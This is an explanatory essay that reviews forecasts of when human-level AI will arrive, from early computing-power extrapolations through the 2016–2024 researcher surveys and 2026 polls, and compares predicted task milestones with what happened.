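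This method assumes that faster computers are all that AI needs. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that comes from steady work, which people can often predict, from progress that needs a new idea, which they usually can't. A forecast based on computing power is sound only if its author can show that no new ideas are needed, and few authors tried.

The method is imprecise even if the assumption is right. Muehlhauser notes that estimates of the brain's computing power differ by many orders of magnitude. If computing power doubles every two years, two people whose estimates differ by a factor of a million will give dates 40 years apart. Under one set of assumptions he cites, the year in which AI competes with a person who earns $100 an hour is 2027, 2043 or 2055, depending on the details.

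Forecasts became much more common from the 1990s, but they came from a small circle. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 individual forecasts in the collection into groups:

- Five were by the earliest AI scientists.
- Eighteen were by futurists who mostly knew one another, many of them through the same mailing lists.
- Twenty-three came from interviews that Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist, conducted in 2011 and 2012.

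Muehlhauser says these 46 make up about 70% of the collection. His page lists another 29 as "other", but that would bring the total to 75 and make the 46 only about 61% of it, so the correct number for "other" is probably 19.

Kruel interviewed a varied group, including a mathematician, a historian and a neurobiologist. But the collectors worked with a research institute whose co-founder belonged to the circle of futurists, and collectors with other contacts might have found quite different forecasts. The forecasters also influenced one another. Muehlhauser noted that expert opinion agreed with forecasts based on computing power, but he thought many experts had probably read Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts, so this agreement is weak evidence that the dates were right.

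Muehlhauser judged from a chart of these predictions and some early surveys that the median predicted date had moved about a year later for every year that passed. We would expect this if forecasters were choosing a comfortable number of years ahead instead of learning from events.

Surveys can reach people who would never publish a prediction. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a short post that Armstrong published on Sotala's behalf, suggests that such people expect slower progress, but its only evidence is the 1972 poll of computer scientists. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom provided a better test by surveying the 100 most-cited living AI scientists. They asked when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. According to Muehlhauser, the median answers were 2024 for a 10% chance, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2070 for a 90% chance. The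 mean for a 50% chance was later, at 2072, because a few people gave very distant dates.

In the same 2015 review, Muehlhauser confidently predicted that by 2025 no machine would be able to learn 95% of occupations within six months and do them as well as the median worker, even at 10,000 times the cost. He was right, since many occupations are manual and no machine of 2025 came close to doing 95% of all occupations.

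### The researcher surveys from 2016 to 2024

Grace and colleagues began the best-known series of surveys in 2016. They invited all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. Their two general questions were about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and full automation of labour (FAOL), which covers every occupation.

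Some respondents gave the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others gave the chance of success within 10, 25 and 50 years. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves and reported the year in which the average reached 50%. This is not the same as the median respondent's opinion. For example, if one person gives a 90% chance by 2050 and another gives 10%, the average is 50%, though neither person gave that estimate.

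After allowing for differences in background, people who gave years expected HLMI about 30% sooner than people who gave probabilities, although the two ways of asking should have produced the same forecast. The researchers did not know which version was more accurate, so they averaged the two.

Where respondents had studied made an even bigger difference. Those with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with one from North America. Seniority and number of citations did not predict the answers.

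The team repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Grace and colleagues report the 2022 and 2023 results. The researchers did not publish the 2024 results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, summarises them.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
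| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Between 2016 and the end of 2024, the forecast time until HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. The forecast date moved 19 years earlier, whereas it would have moved eight years later if researchers had kept saying "in 45 years". Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. *Forecasting AI Progress* reported a separate 2019 survey of 296 researchers, which found no significant change in the forecast date for human-level AI, although respondents expected many individual milestones sooner than the 2016 group had.

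Respondents were therefore probably reacting to what they saw machines do. The change could also be partly due to who took part, since the 2016 survey covered two conferences and the 2024 survey six publication venues. In 2024 only about 10% of the people invited replied. Portfolio reports that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less. The answers were 21 months old when they were published.

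### How the task forecasts turned out

The 2016 survey is especially useful because it also covered 32 specific tasks and several occupations. Grace and colleagues reported that respondents expected machines to be able to do 20 of the 32 tasks within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. The table gives some of the clearer cases, with forecast years rounded.

| Task or occupation | Forecast | What happened | Error |
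|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | A program called Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 | About 1 year too late |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Robots could fold clothes by 2025, but more slowly than people | At least 3 years too early |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 usual test games in 2020 | 5 years too late |
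| Write a good school history essay | 2026 | ChatGPT could do this in 2022 | 4 years too late |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2 outscored them in 2025 | 25 years too late |
| Truck driver | 2027 | A few driverless trucks have run on one Texas route | Open |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | Not yet | Open |
| Surgeon | 2053 | Not yet | Open |

The Putnam is a contest for North American university students, and even strong entrants often score close to zero. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the model used a great deal of computing power and wasn't held to the students' time limit. But even if models had needed a few more years to pass a fair test, the forecast would still have been about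 20 years too late.

Respondents had expected machines to fold laundry 28 years before they managed the Putnam, but machines managed the Putnam first. Moravec's paradox predicts this kind of mistake, because folding a shirt is easy for almost everyone and the contest is hard even for gifted students. Many of the respondents, who were machine learning researchers, must have known about the paradox, but knowing that handling objects is hard did not help them foresee how soon machines would succeed at mathematics.

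Many of the dates in the table are still in the future, so it cannot show whether researchers' forecasts are usually too early or too late. Under the fair scoring rule for unfinished lists, the Putnam forecast counts as only one year off so far.

The truck forecast is probably too early. The survey required machines to do the job better and more cheaply than human drivers, and driverless trucks would have to improve very quickly to meet that standard across the whole occupation by 2027.

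The 2023 survey asked about newer skills, and Grace and colleagues report that respondents gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to build a payment processing site and fine-tune a language model by 2028. Software that writes and runs its own code can arguably do both in 2026, so the 2028 date will probably prove slightly late.

### Why occupations get later dates than tasks

FAOL should arrive at about the same time as HLMI, since occupations are made up of tasks, but all four surveys put FAOL at least 56 years later. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that different participants answered the two questions, so no individual had to give contradictory answers. But chance differences between the two groups are unlikely to have produced a large gap in the same direction four times. According to Portfolio, the researchers are unsure why the gap is so big.

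Zvi suggests in *AI Impacts Survey* that respondents might expect people to keep AI out of at least one job. This may explain some answers, but anyone who answered this way overlooked the wording, because FAOL is defined only by whether machines "could be built" to do the work.

Another possibility is that "all occupations" makes people search for the hardest job they can think of, whereas "every task" is too abstract to prompt the same search. The 2016 results suggest that this can't be the whole explanation. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines could do the job of an AI researcher. Respondents educated in Europe said 80 years, those educated in Asia 109 and those educated in North America 124. (The paper's table seems to mix up the labels of three other jobs, but these figures fit none of them.)

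All three dates for this job are later than the 45 years that the whole sample gave for every task. The contradiction is clearest in the Asian-educated group, which expected machines to do every task in 30 years but AI research in 109. Both forecasts cannot be right, because AI research is one of the things people do for pay, and a narrow ability cannot arrive after a general one that includes it. Perhaps when people are asked about a job by name, especially their own, they think of responsibilities they forget when asked about tasks.

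The averaging method makes the gap look larger. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* shows that, under the original method of averaging probabilities, the 2023 answers gave an 80% chance of FAOL by 2843. Some respondents gave extremely distant dates, and averaging gives them a lot of influence. The reanalysis combined the HLMI and FAOL answers, fitted more flexible curves and took the median across respondents. It found a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

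The combined date of 2073 is a reasonable summary if both questions describe the same event and each wording distorts the answers in a different direction. If respondents had two events in mind, it is not a forecast of either. The reanalysis also found that people have reported the HLMI date far more widely than the FAOL date, which makes researchers seem to expect human-level AI sooner than their full answers suggest.

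The gap also matters when comparing narrow dates with general ones. Truck driving and surgery are occupations, so they are best compared with FAOL. Proving theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal is a task, so it is best compared with HLMI. Respondents expected machines to do that in about 2060, only a year before they could do every task. The often-quoted gap of 34 years between truck driving and HLMI mixes the two wordings. Comparing truck driving with FAOL avoids this and gives a gap of 111 years. Researchers expected driving to come well before general intelligence, but the survey doesn't show whether they thought the gap would be closer to 30 years or to 100.

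### Whether human-level AI has arrived by 2026

The news outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the poll meant a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training.

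About 22% said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Only 4% thought it impossible. The median answer therefore falls between 2029 and 2031. But 52% also said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 19 of the 103 respondents said both this and that AGI was here or less than about five years away. They may expect the breakthrough soon, or think it has already happened. The sample is too small to give a precise picture of the field, but it shows that researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists.

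Much of the dispute is about how wide "a wide range" has to be. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the broadest evidence. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 assessments of AI on over 6,000 job tasks that involve only text. In mid-2024, models succeeded at roughly 60% of tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and by the third quarter of 2025 at more than 70%. If the trend continues, the best models will do most text tasks to a minimally acceptable standard 88 to 97% of the time by 2030.

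Someone who thinks AGI has arrived can point out that no person could do 70% of such varied work, and a sceptic can reply that a worker who failed at nearly a third of it would soon lose the job. A model can also have a high success rate on single tasks and still be unlikely to complete a whole job. If a job consists of 20 tasks and successes are independent, a model that succeeds at each task 88% of the time will complete all 20 only 8% of the time. A model that succeeds at each 97% of the time will complete all 20 54% of the time. None of these figures covers physical work, which HLMI and FAOL include.

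Mertens and colleagues also found that performance rose gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. This suggests that progress on different text tasks is strongly correlated, which would shorten the time between the first narrow abilities and a general ability to do desk work.

Alexander, who graded the 2016 task forecasts, takes a position between the two sides. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he writes that AI is in a sense already intelligent enough for most office jobs, because it can answer questions about quantum physics. He thinks it still falls short because it gets confused, makes things up, shows little initiative and often misunderstands its situation.

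### Forecasts that are still open

Current forecasts range from the next few years to the end of the century, and much of the spread comes from their definitions.

| Forecast | Event | Year of the 50% chance or middle answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernews poll, October 2026 | A wide range of intellectual tasks, at the level of a well-trained person | 2029 to 2031 |
| Alexander | Intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
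| Researcher survey, 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Researcher survey, 2024 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |

The dates get later as the definitions get stricter, although the last two definitions should give nearly the same date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power mostly give dates in the 2030s for AGI. The review defines AGI by measurable performance on tasks and warns that other definitions lead to different forecasts.

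The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, regularly questions a panel of AI experts. Portfolio reports that the panel expects generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public expects 10%. The median expert on the panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

*Introducing LEAP*, a discussion of the project, describes a question about how AI will look in 2030. On average, experts expected 23% of the panel to choose the "rapid" scenario as the closest match when that year came. This does not mean that they gave rapid progress a 23% chance, because an expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The institute changed its report to make this clear after a critic pointed out the problem.

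People who build AI expect faster progress than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American adults and the staff of Anthropic, the AI company that published the study. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then.

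Anthropic's staff see new models early, and they are a self-selected group who believe in the technology. They may see the future of their own jobs differently from American adults partly because the jobs themselves differ. A programmer and a nurse, for example, could both be right about how much of their own work AI will do by 2030. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of American adults said that it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less.

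An accurate date for AGI would not tell us when AI will be doing most of the work. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander separates the year when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs from the year when it does half of them. He thinks the gap is as likely as not to be ten years or less. Personal computers were invaluable for most jobs about 20 years before most jobs used them. Alexander expects AI to spread faster because its early adoption has been quicker, though companies will still have to get past regulation and adapt it to each kind of work.
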